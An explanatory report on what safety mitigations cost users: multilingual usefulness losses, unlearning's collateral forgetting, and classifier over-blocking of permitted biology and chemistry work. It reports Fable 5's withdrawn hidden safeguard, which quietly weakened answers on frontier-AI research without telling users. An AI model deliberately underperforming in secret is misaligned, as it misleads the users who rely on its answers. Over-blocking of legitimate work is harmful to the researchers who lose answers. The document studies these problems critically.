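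Substitutes work less well for people who do not know what to look for. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a factual knowledge test from the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis, makes this point about models with web search. A model asked about MCP, for example, has to know that it stands for Model Context Protocol to search for the right thing. The same surely applies to people. Someone who wants a mayor's date of birth can easily look it up, but if a chatbot no longer mentions that the mayor once exposed a bribery scandal, a user may not know to look for it.

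The value of a substitute also depends on what other companies do. When ChatGPT blocks a name, a rival chatbot is a good substitute unless its developer has received the same complaint and added the same filter.

### Safety Cost in six languages

Safety training can also make answers less useful without causing a refusal. In August 2026, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured this with paired comparisons of whole answers. They took four open models and compared each with a modified version that no longer had its refusal behaviour. Their measure, called Safety Cost, is

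Cost_L = P(the version without safety training is preferred | language L).

The difference from English is Cost_L − Cost_English. A Cost of 50 per cent means that neither version is preferred overall, and a lower Cost means that the safety-trained version is preferred.

Yoon and colleagues drew 100 harmless prompts each from XSTest, OR-Bench and the hard part of OR-Bench, and had GPT-4o translate them from English into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. This produced 1,800 prompts in six languages and 7,200 pairs of answers across the four models. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged each pair twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time. Its instructions were to prefer the more informative and useful answer and not to reward refusals. It graded on a five-point scale, so the published figures are average weighted scores rather than simple win rates.

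| Model | Cost in English | Average cost in the other five languages | Difference in percentage points | Difference when answers are of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 18% | 37% | +19 | +13 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28% | 39% | +11 | +8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 51% | +1 | 0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57% | 47% | −10 | −6 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that people who use languages other than English consistently lose more to mitigations than English speakers do. Their results support this for only two of the four models. The average difference is almost zero for Llama and reversed for Qwen3.

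Most of the measured losses are also below 50 per cent. For Gemma, the judge preferred the safety-trained version in every language, but by a smaller margin outside English. This suggests that Korean and Thai speakers gain less than English speakers from using the safety-trained version instead of the modified one. It is not evidence that they would get better answers from the modified version.

The paper explains the result for Qwen3 by arguing that its safety training often fails to take effect outside English, so the training neither protects users nor makes answers worse. The safety figures only weakly support this. On a separate test with harmful prompts, Qwen3 gave unsafe answers 6.7 per cent of the time in both English and Thai. The rate was lower in Chinese and much higher only in Korean, at 10.2 per cent.

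### Losses without refusals

Refusals explain much of the difference between languages on the hard part of OR-Bench. The safety-trained Gemma refused 22 per cent of these prompts in English and 53 per cent in Vietnamese, while the modified version refused none in either language. The loss of accurate information was 24 per cent in English and 54 per cent in Vietnamese.

On the easier prompts, information loss differed between English and Korean in ways that refusal rates did not reflect. Qwen2.5 refused 1 per cent of the ordinary OR-Bench prompts in both languages and its modified version refused none, but the information loss was 18.8 per cent in English and 28 per cent in Korean. On XSTest, Gemma refused slightly fewer prompts in Korean than in English, but its information loss was 17 percentage points higher in Korean.

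Yoon and colleagues took the pairs in which both versions had answered and used GPT-4.1 to label the reasons in the judge's explanations. The most common reason for all four models was informativeness, which covers practical detail and how much of the subject an answer deals with. Accuracy and clear organisation came next.

One published example is a question about how to test security cameras. The safety-trained version of Qwen2.5 gave ten steps and the modified version gave fourteen, including tests of camera movement and connected alarms. The judge found no errors in either answer and slightly preferred the longer one. Neither version refused, but a user with the shorter list might not notice that an alarm did not work.

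Yoon and colleagues infer that safety training reduces the depth and accuracy of answers. The labels alone cannot establish that, because they record why an answer was preferred whichever version won. Informativeness often decided the comparison, but in some of those cases the safety-trained answer was the more informative one. Length also explains part of the result, since the differences from English for Gemma and Qwen2.5 shrank by about 30 per cent when Yoon and colleagues compared only answers of similar length. Some of the extra length may have been useful information, so the smaller figures probably underestimate what users lose.

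### How far to trust the comparison

The modified models are imperfect stand-ins for models that never had safety training. On general tests in several languages, the modified versions of Gemma and Qwen3 scored almost 4 points lower than the originals, while those of Llama and Qwen2.5 dropped by less than 1 point. This damage makes the judge less likely to favor the modified models' answers, which lowers the measured loss of information, so the absolute losses reported for Gemma and Qwen3 are probably too low.

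The difference from English is more trustworthy if the damage is similar in every language. For Gemma, the damage was slightly greater outside English, which would make the measured difference too small. For Qwen2.5, the damage was greater in English, which could make the measured difference too large. But when Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison with 300 ordinary instructions unrelated to safety, the difference for Qwen2.5 disappeared, so uneven damage is unlikely to be the main cause. For Gemma, the difference fell from 19 points to 6, so about a third of the original difference may have little to do with safety-sensitive questions.

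They also trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model from the same starting point, one on 20,000 safety examples and the other on the same number of ordinary instructions, so neither had to be modified afterwards. The loss was 57.9 per cent in English and between 39.5 and 43.8 per cent in four other languages. This is better evidence that safety training can make harmless answers less useful, at least in English. It also reproduces the reversed pattern of the larger Qwen3. The stronger effect in English is unsurprising because all the safety examples were in English, and the experiment does not test the differences found in Gemma and Qwen2.5. A developer measuring its own mitigation can avoid needing a stand-in by keeping the version from before the change.

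To check the judge's decisions, three volunteers, one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese, each compared about 100 pairs without seeing the judge's choices. When both the volunteer and the judge picked a winner, they picked the same one in 88 to 93 per cent of cases. Most of their disagreements were about whether a pair was a tie. These results are good support for using the judge to measure preference in those languages, but nobody checked Vietnamese, Arabic or Thai, and Gemma's largest difference from English was in Thai. Because each language had only one volunteer, the check also cannot show how often two people would disagree with each other.

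Preferring an answer also does not necessarily mean that it is more accurate. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared clinicians' preferences between medical answers with the same clinicians' ratings of accuracy. In 39 per cent of 5,164 comparisons, the preferred answer was rated no more accurate than the rejected one, though it was rated less accurate in only 2.1 per cent. Safety Cost is a good way to find answers that have become less useful, but to count the correct facts that users have lost, an evaluator would still have to check the statements in both answers against sources.

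### When silence is better than an answer

Declining to answer helps most when a model would otherwise guess wrong. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' test, measures this with questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all replies that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals, so the rate can be high even if a model makes few mistakes overall.

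Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the test, answered 79 per cent of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it answered about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly and gave partial or no answers to about 9 per cent. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, is therefore about 57 per cent (12 of 21).

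If a filter blocked all 100 questions, users would lose 79 correct answers and avoid 12 wrong ones. If training made the model decline only the 21 questions it could not answer correctly, users would avoid the same 12 errors without losing any correct answers. No real training method separates the questions a model can answer from those it can't this perfectly, as Yang and colleagues' results with Llama 2 show.

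Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of only 4 per cent at its high setting, which is the share of the questions it does not answer correctly that it gets wrong rather than leaves unanswered. More caution could prevent very few further errors, and it might make the model withhold correct answers.

A model can make fewer wrong guesses without giving fewer correct answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the hallucination rate of OpenAI's best model fell from 92 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. These are overall figures for two different models, so they do not show whether GPT-6 Astra declined to answer some questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had answered correctly.

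The effect of a block also changes as models improve. When Artificial Analysis introduced the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one, so for most models, blocking every question would have prevented more wrong answers than correct ones. Claude Fable 5.2 now gives more than six correct answers for each wrong one, even though Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy. A developer that blocked a subject in 2025 would therefore need to repeat the comparison with its current model.

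## What else a model forgets when a person or topic is erased

Complainants such as noyb worry that a false story may remain in a system even after the chatbot stops repeating it. Developers use unlearning to remove the knowledge itself, but a model doesn't store each fact in a separate place, so removing one can unintentionally damage answers about other people and subjects, which is called collateral forgetting.

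### How unlearning works

A developer first collects the material the model should forget, called the forget set. For a person, this is usually a list of questions and answers about them. *Confess What You Know* (2026) explains that in many benchmarks, researchers invent people and first train the model on their biographies, so the forget set matches what the model has learned about them. Nobody has a complete list of what a model has learned about a real person, though most methods assume that the forget set is complete.

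The developer then chooses a retain set, which contains examples of what the model should keep, and trains the model on both sets. Finally, the developer tests what the model has forgotten and what it has kept, ideally with questions that played no part in the training. A typical training objective is

L(θ) = L_retain(θ) + β L_forget(θ),

where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. L_retain is small when the model still answers the retain set as it should, and L_forget is small when it no longer gives the erased answers. Training looks for values of θ that make the sum as small as possible.

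Methods differ mainly in L_forget. Gradient ascent, the simplest, makes the erased answers less and less probable. Other methods train the model to refuse instead. The weight β sets how much forgetting counts relative to retention. A high β usually erases more and damages more, while a β close to zero leaves the model almost unchanged. β is a training setting and does not measure how many lost answers a developer would accept for one erased fact. The relative effect of the forgetting and retention terms can also change greatly during training, so some methods adjust the balance as they go.

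### Damage that an average hides

Many developers check for damage with a general knowledge test such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Suppose such a test has 10,000 questions and 50 of them are about people who worked with the erased person. If the model forgets all 50 answers, its score falls by only half a percentage point.

In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this in language models. They erased four topics one after another: the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. They then asked about other facts on the same subjects, such as the year of Challenger's first flight. The table gives their results for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. An erased fact counts as still known if the model gives it in answer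 to any of several differently worded questions.

| Unlearning method | Erased facts still known | Other facts on the same subjects | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 95% | 44.0% | 58.0% |
| GradDiff | 38% | 17.3% | 57.2% |
| PDU | 33% | 30.7% | 58.5% |
| NPO | 29% | 24.0% | 58.2% |
| JensUn | 14% | 25.3% | 58.9% |
| JensUn++ | 3% | 38.7% | 57.8% |

Every method kept the model's MMLU score within one point of the original, but GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with a retention term, removed about three-fifths of the model's accuracy on closely related facts. JensUn++ erased the most and damaged those facts the least, so erasing a topic more thoroughly does not always do more damage to related knowledge. Peleg and colleagues designed JensUn++ themselves and tuned all the methods on one of the four topics, so it may do less well elsewhere.

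Even JensUn++ lost harmless facts about the people involved. After Jobs's medical history was erased, the model would no longer name the college friend who went to India with him in 1974. Models treated with two other methods, GradDiff and NPO, created a new problem for the complainant by inventing scandals when asked about a 2007 incident in Spears's life. A test that checked only whether the erased fact was gone would count those answers as successes.

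The choice of retain set matters as much as the method. For the Challenger topic, Peleg and colleagues also ran GradDiff with a narrower retain set that left out questions about the shuttle itself and unrelated uses of its name. The model then answered 23.8 per cent of the full retain set correctly, compared with 45.2 per cent after training on the full set and 51.1 per cent before unlearning.

### Two experiments with images

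Studies of image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, help explain where the damage falls. Their figures do not carry over to a chatbot's knowledge of people. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, first analysed gradient ascent in a simple linear model. They found that the extra error on a retained example is roughly

c × (overlap with the deleted example)²,

where the overlap measures how far the two examples share features and c is the same for every retained example. An example with half the overlap therefore suffers a quarter of the extra error.

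They then made a classifier forget half of its couch pictures from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, and compared it with a classifier retrained from scratch without those pictures. After gradient ascent, accuracy on all retained pictures was 98.6 per cent, 1.3 points below the retrained model, but accuracy on the retained couch pictures was 66.6 per cent, 33.1 points below. The retained couch pictures make up about one in 200 of all retained pictures, so they account for less than 0.2 points of the overall fall.

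Dolgova and Stich reduced the damage with a small helper model trained on the retained pictures most similar to the deleted ones. They used the helper's predictions as targets for the deleted pictures, in place of the usual arbitrary targets. Accuracy on the retained couch pictures came within 2.2 points of the retrained model's. On new couch pictures it was 6.6 points below the retrained model's, compared with 18.6 points below for gradient ascent. Training on retained examples can thus restore accuracy on those examples without fully restoring it on similar ones, so an evaluator should test with questions from outside the retain set.

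Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one isolates the damage that the unlearning method could have avoided. Users also lose whatever retraining would have removed, so a measure of their information loss should use the original model as its baseline.

Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, got a different result. They deleted a random 5,000 of 40,000 training pictures from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. For each deleted picture, they found the most similar retained picture in the same category, which gave 4,575 different pictures. They tested an existing method that resets the parts of the network most important to the deleted pictures and then retrains those parts. It fell 0.49 points short of a fully retrained model on all retained pictures, but only 0.31 points short on the similar ones. (The paper's discussion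 gives 0.49 for the similar pictures, which contradicts its table of results.) A version that also took into account which parts were important to the retained pictures cut the gaps to 0.11 and 0.04 points.

Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model recovered the similar pictures more easily because the retain set held many lookalikes, while rare pictures had few. The deletions also differed, because Dolgova and Stich removed half of a single category. The gaps in the CIFAR-10 study are small enough that chance may explain some of them, but the result is a good reason to test more than the closest neighbours. If language models behave the same way, they may be more likely to lose information about an obscure colleague of the erased person than about a famous one.

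### Measuring the spread in language models

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measure how damage changes with distance from an erased topic. They started with 584 topics from a test of dangerous biological knowledge and ranked the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest in meaning to each one. Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote five multiple-choice questions per article, which produced 352,961 different questions. The ripple effect at distance d is

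R(d) = average accuracy before unlearning − average accuracy after it,

for questions about articles at that distance. For the influenza B virus, the closest articles include influenza A, those a few hundred places away include herd immunity, and those beyond about 500 are mostly unrelated.

All eight unlearning methods tested on Llama 3 8B reduced accuracy most near the erased topics. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance from those topics, but GradDiff and TAR caused steep losses at every distance. ELM's curve looked almost the same on four base models, which suggests that the pattern depends mostly on the method.

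Some of the loss close to a dangerous topic is intentional, so readers cannot tell from the curve alone how much of the forgetting is unwanted. The models did much better on questions about the closest articles than on the original test of dangerous knowledge. Rinberg and colleagues infer that the methods suppress particular wordings more than the underlying knowledge.

Benchmarks for erasing a person from a model choose neighbours in different ways. *RWKU* (2024) takes its neighbour questions from pages linked on a famous person's Wikipedia page, so it measures damage to closely connected subjects. *Opt-Out* (2024) uses only people whose pages and the erased person's page link to each other, and puts facts about these neighbours in the retain set. It found 144 neighbours for 20 erased people. *PRMU* (2026), a benchmark for models that also process images, picks five people who resemble the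 erased person in occupation, nationality, birth year, popularity and appearance. It can therefore detect damage to people who have no connection with the erased person.

Erasing a topic can harm a model's answers to similarly worded questions more than its answers about similar subjects. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) describes earlier work in which answers suffered most on questions phrased like those in the forget set. A model that has learned not to say where one person was born may stop answering that question about others. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar effect when erasing 20 real people from Llama 3, with several existing methods making the model claim ignorance about other people almost as readily as about those 20.

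A model can also fail to answer a harmless question because the user mentions the erased topic in passing. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a model after a method called RMU had removed dangerous biological knowledge. The model scored 56.4 per cent on ordinary MMLU questions but 29.4 per cent when a question about the removed subject came first, and guessing would score 25 per cent. It answered "chlorophyll" when asked what makes plants green, but produced gibberish when the question followed an introduction about biosecurity. The introductory question may itself be distracting, but a model treated with the paper's own method still scored 43.0 per cent with it, so RMU probably caused at least half of the drop. A user whose letter mentions an erased person could have the same problem.

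### Training a model to refuse by name

*Learning to Refuse* (2024) was an early attempt to protect real people by training a model to refuse questions about them. Liu, Zhu and colleagues collected 2,492 people from Wikipedia, with 20 questions about each, and selected 466 about whom Llama 3 8B had good knowledge. They assigned a tenth of the 466 to the forget set and the rest to the retain set. For the forget set, they replaced the correct answers with refusals that named the person, along the lines of "I'm afraid I can't help with inquiries about [name]." They also put the forget-set names into questions about other people, so that the model would refuse any question that contained a protected name.

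They tested the model on questions it had not seen in training and expressed the results relative to its original accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy lost on protected people | Accuracy kept on other people |
|---|---|---|
| General "I don't know" answers | 96.2% | 52.0% |
| Refusals that name the person | 93.7% | 67.8% |
| The same, with a different retention term | 81.1% | 76.3% |
| The same, with no retention term | 100% | 0.06% |

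Naming the person helped, but the version with the best average score still lost almost a third of the model's accuracy about people who had not asked to be erased. Its average on five general language tasks fell only from 62.5 to 60.8 per cent, so those tasks would barely have shown the loss. The grader accepted any answer that did not contradict the reference, so vague replies may have inflated the retained accuracy.

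Results were much worse when Liu and colleagues protected only 1 per cent of the 466 people, or about five. The model kept 28.5 per cent of its accuracy on the others, probably because they limited the number of retained examples to the number of forget examples. A small request therefore left very few examples about everyone else to train on. A developer handling one complaint would need a far larger retain set.

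The model is now old, and current methods may do better. The experiment also counted the loss of every fact about a protected person as a success. If that person had complained about only one false statement, most of what the model lost would be accurate information that other users might want.

### People with the same name

No published unlearning test appears to check what a model forgets about other people with the erased person's name. This matters because shared names are common. *We are not alone! (at least, most of us)* (2017) found that most people in a large population share their first and last names with someone else.

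A few experiments come close to measuring whether erasing one person or topic affects others with the same name. *CodeUnlearn* (2024) erased the first name "Julien" from a model and tracked the effect on text with and without the name, but did not distinguish between different people called Julien. RippleBench's neighbours for Agent Orange, the herbicide, include an album of the same name, but the benchmark does not score topics that share a name separately.

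The nearest equivalent is a group of questions from Peleg and colleagues that reuse words from the erased topic in another sense. One asks for the depth of Challenger Deep, the deepest known point of the Mariana Trench. Training on the narrower question set lowered accuracy on this group from 70 per cent to 42 per cent with GradDiff and 56 per cent with RMU. The RMU model was affected by "Challenger" but not by "challenger". A personal name could easily have the same effect, and this seems especially likely with Liu and colleagues' training, which attached refusals to names.

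### A question set for one erased person

A developer who erases one person from a model can combine these tests into one set of questions. The examples below are for a hypothetical case in which OpenAI used unlearning to remove the false bribery story about Brian Hood.

| Part | Example | What it would detect |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed claim | Was Hood found guilty in the bribery case? | Whether the false story survives, and whether a correction or silence has replaced it |
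| Other facts about him | Where did Hood work when he exposed the bribery? | Loss of accurate facts that nobody disputed |
| Associates | What position did one of his colleagues hold? | Damage to people who often appear in the same texts |
| Namesakes | What is another Brian Hood, identified by job and country, known for? | A reaction to the name instead of the person |
| Wider topic | Who owns Note Printing Australia? | Loss of knowledge about the company and the scandal |
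| Unrelated controls | Where did an unconnected engineer work in 1998? | General damage, or a reaction to the form of the question |

The disputed claim needs to be tested in several wordings. In the narrower Challenger test, direct questions suggested that RMU had erased all but 4 per cent of the facts, but reversed and indirect questions recovered every fact. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that paraphrases left in a language model's training data can preserve an erased example's influence. In its image tests, slightly altered copies had a similar effect even after the model was retrained from scratch. Erasing the paraphrases too would make forgetting more thorough, but it could also remove more of the accurate text around them.

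The associates should include obscure people as well as those with popular Wikipedia pages. Some controls should copy the wording of the forget set, and others should mention Hood in passing, for example in a request to correct the spelling in a letter. None of the test questions should appear in the retain set.

The developer should report each part separately, because a large group of easy controls would hide a loss among the namesakes. Each part also needs enough questions to detect a loss. If unlearning removes 5 per cent of the model's correct answers about namesakes, a test with ten independent questions has a 60 per cent chance of showing no loss. With 60 questions, that chance falls to about 5 per cent.

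## Measuring wrongly blocked requests in live systems

How many people lose an answer to a safety classifier depends on its error rate and on the requests that the service actually receives.

### From an error rate to a number of people

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its classifier blocks 95 per cent of the harmful requests and 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones.

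| Requests | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 50,000 | about 9,949,900 | 9,999,900 |

The classifier blocks about 526 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops, and only 0.2 per cent of the requests it blocks are harmful. In general,

harmless requests blocked = *N* × (1 − *p*) × *f*

harmful requests stopped = *N* × *p* × *c*,

where *N* is the number of requests, *p* the share that are harmful, *f* the false positive rate and *c* the share of harmful requests caught. The result depends heavily on *p*. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, the same classifier would stop 9,500 harmful requests and block 49,950 harmless ones, or about five for each harmful one. Developers can only estimate *p*, because people with harmful aims often disguise their requests.

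The formulas count requests rather than people. The 50,000 blocked requests could come from 50,000 people who each lose one answer or from 500 people who each lose a hundred. In practice, errors cluster around certain subjects, so most users never have a request wrongly blocked and a few have it happen constantly. If the errors fell at random instead, someone who sent 20 requests a day would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one wrongful block within a month. To see who is affected, a developer needs to count the separate accounts and sort the blocks by subject.

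### How an average hides specialists

Early figures from live traffic show this clustering. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic trained from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. A prototype refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot service, which made it useless as a product. The researchers then wrote much fuller rules about harmless content and trained new classifiers to block information about chemical weapons. They set limits in advance on extra refusals for several sets of prompts, then chose the settings that stopped the most attacks within those limits.

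On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the new classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Chemists would have been refused more often, especially on advanced questions. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50 per cent of the school- and college-level chemistry questions in MMLU and 26.05 per cent of the graduate-level chemistry questions in GPQA. Sharma and colleagues suspected that the classifiers were not capable enough at advanced chemistry to recognise these questions as harmless. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection.

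Exam questions poorly represent what chemists ask a chatbot, so the researchers also tested 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. The model itself refused 3.6 per cent of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4 per cent. That second figure is nine times the increase in refusals that the classifiers caused in general traffic. It may be slightly too low, because the researchers had used other WildChat conversations to choose the classifiers' settings.

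As with the filter on names, the average block rate can be low even when a few people lose a lot. If 1 conversation in 100 concerned advanced chemistry, and the classifiers blocked 26.05 per cent of those and 0.12 per cent of the rest, the average would be 0.38 per cent.

### The fallbacks in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities. When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, the request fell back to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and the user was notified. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests.

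The 5 per cent figure counts every session with at least one fallback, whether one question triggered a fallback or all of them did. It also includes requests that Anthropic meant to block, so it is not a false positive rate. The figure is an average over all users. Anthropic had arranged for most biology and chemistry requests to fall back, so for a biologist the share was presumably close to 100 per cent.

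*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test from June 2026 by a pseudonymous author, supports this. The author sent Fable 5 the first 15 MMLU questions in each of eight subjects through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Fable 5 blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, 11 on virology, 9 on college chemistry and 8 on college medicine. It blocked none on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

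Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample, but even a classifier that blocked 80 per cent of school biology questions would have less than a 4 per cent chance of blocking all 15. The overall rate of 36 per cent is much less informative, because it depends on the author's choice of subjects.

Professional testers got very different rates for the same reason. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collected their results. Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on about 8 per cent of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Fable 5 reportedly refused about 35 per cent of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. The testing company Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100 per cent on biology and cybersecurity questions. These rates are compatible with Anthropic's 5 per cent, since most people use the model for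 other things.

Vals AI also scored Fable 5 in two ways. In one, Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. In the other, every refusal counted as a failure.

| Test | Score with fallback answers | Score with refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

Fable 5's overall score barely changed, but its score on GPQA Diamond fell by 37.62 percentage points, which moved it from second place to 94th. Someone who looked only at the overall score would conclude that users lost almost nothing to the safeguards.

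The way a user reached the model determines which of the two GPQA scores describes their loss. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the apps switched to Opus automatically when a request was flagged, but the API blocked the request unless the programmer had set up a fallback. Without a fallback, a program that relied on Fable 5 for these science questions would have lost about two-fifths of its correct answers. A fallback would have kept the loss below 7 percentage points, because the score with it was 93.18 per cent and even a perfect model could score only 100.

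Exam questions probably make fallback look better than it is on harder work, where the gap between the two models is wider. A later pair of models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, allows something close to a comparison of answers with and without a mitigation. They are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable scores 55.8 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, and Mythos scores 60.9 per cent. Some of that 5-point difference could be chance, but Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards probably lower Fable's results.

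In the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic also reports very low rates of over-refusal on sensitive subjects such as user wellbeing and political bias. Those results describe how the model itself responds, so they don't show how often a separate classifier stops a biology question from reaching it.

### Safeguards that users could not see

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that users could not detect. The original system card said the model would identify requests aimed at developing frontier language models and become less effective at them without notifying the user. Anthropic reversed the policy within two days, after an outcry from AI researchers. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's apology to Wired and its promise that future flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

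Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because it could release a hidden one quickly and "with very few false positives". It argued that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time, whereas a hidden one could have a narrower target. It then called hiding the safeguard the wrong trade-off, because users should know what safeguards exist and why.

Even if the hidden safeguard did flag fewer harmless requests, each mistake could have done more damage than a visible refusal. A user who sees a refusal can rephrase the question or try another model, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may believe it is the best available and build on it. Nobody outside the company could have checked the claim about false positives, because the affected users had no reason to complain and an outside tester would have seen only a model that was unexpectedly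 bad at some tasks.

### The August revision and the missing half of the comparison

Biology users complained about Claude Fable 5's safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that harmless requests had triggered them, some sessions had stopped mid-task, and the blocking had become a running joke. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent.

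Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) also explains why the company initially blocked almost all biology. Anthropic's assessments suggested that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they could not find elsewhere. Dangerous requests can look like ordinary research. Making a live vaccine, for example, involves growing the pathogen. The company judged that misuse could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

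The strength of this argument depends on what the release is compared with. Biologists lost a great deal compared with having Fable 5 without a biology classifier, but compared with no release at all they lost almost nothing, because they could still use Opus 4.8, and users in every other field gained. Anthropic could also have waited to release Fable 5 with the more precise classifier, which the August update suggests would have taken about two more months. Whether the earlier release was worth two months of blocked biology questions depends partly on how to weigh a rare catastrophe against many small losses.

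In August, the 85 per cent figure was for all biology-related fallbacks. In September, Anthropic wrote more narrowly that the safeguards fired 85 per cent less often for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Neither claim includes the number of fallbacks before or after the change, so nobody outside Anthropic can calculate how many people regained access to answers.

Anthropic's definition of a false positive also leaves out some third parties. It covers only cases where the classifier fires on content it was not intended to block. Anthropic intended the classifier to block virology, toxicology and molecular design, and requests on these topics were still redirected after the update, now to the newer Opus 5. A toxicologist developing an antidote would therefore lose access to answers from Fable 5, the stronger model, but this would not count as a false positive. Anthropic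 acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research and promised separate access for vetted scientists.

A rule change can also reduce the count without making a classifier more accurate. When Fable 5.1 appeared in September, Anthropic expected its cybersecurity safeguards to trigger about 60 per cent less often per Claude Code session, partly because it now allowed users to search for software vulnerabilities, which it had previously blocked. Users gain answers whether the rules or the classifier changed, but the 60 per cent figure does not measure how much better the classifier had become at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

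Anthropic did not publish a corresponding rate of missed harmful requests with the August update. It wrote only that it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. The new classifier may be more accurate, blocking fewer harmless requests while catching as many harmful ones as before. But if the old one caught 99 of 100 harmful requests and the new one catches 90, harmless users got some of their answers back because Anthropic accepted more risk.

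Anthropic has published more about missed requests in cybersecurity. At launch, it reported that Fable 5 had complied with none of the harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks that one outside partner tried. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that US export controls forced the model offline in June, and that Anthropic brought it back with a classifier that blocked, in over 99 per cent of cases, the attack technique behind those controls. Neither result gives a general miss rate or concerns biology.

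Later documents have not filled the gap for biology. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that the company kept Fable 5's biological safeguards, but gives no miss rate for them. For cybersecurity, the card includes tests of how well the safeguards cover harmful requests. Its summary also says that the safety margin is wider because the model is more capable, so the classifiers still block some harmless uses, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch. Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, keeps strong safeguards in both fields. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs biomedical and security organisations to apply for access to Mythos through the company's expanded verification programmes.

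### OpenAI's limits on information about mass attacks

Users can lose accurate information even if a safeguard never makes a mistake. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, quotes the company as saying the limits apply "regardless of a user’s age or reason for asking". They also apply to details available elsewhere online.

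Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to introduce limits over the following weeks on what ChatGPT says about attacks. ChatGPT would not reconstruct an attack, including details of the weapons and equipment and how the attacker obtained them, and would avoid comparing in detail how much harm different attacks caused. Users could still ask how attacks affected victims and communities, and how to recognise warning signs.

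Six months earlier, OpenAI had recognised in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that people ask about violence because of the news, or for historical, political or personal reasons, and had described training ChatGPT to tell such conversations from dangerous ones. The October rule restricts certain details in both kinds of conversation. A journalist who asks whether past attackers bought their guns legally, a central question in debates about gun law, may now get a vaguer answer.

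A false positive rate would not include that loss, because ChatGPT would be following the rule correctly. Only a paired comparison of answers would reveal it. The net loss may be small, because many users can find the details in news archives or official reports. The protection may also be small, because a would-be attacker can read the same sources, although a chatbot that assembles scattered details into one account could save him a good deal of work.

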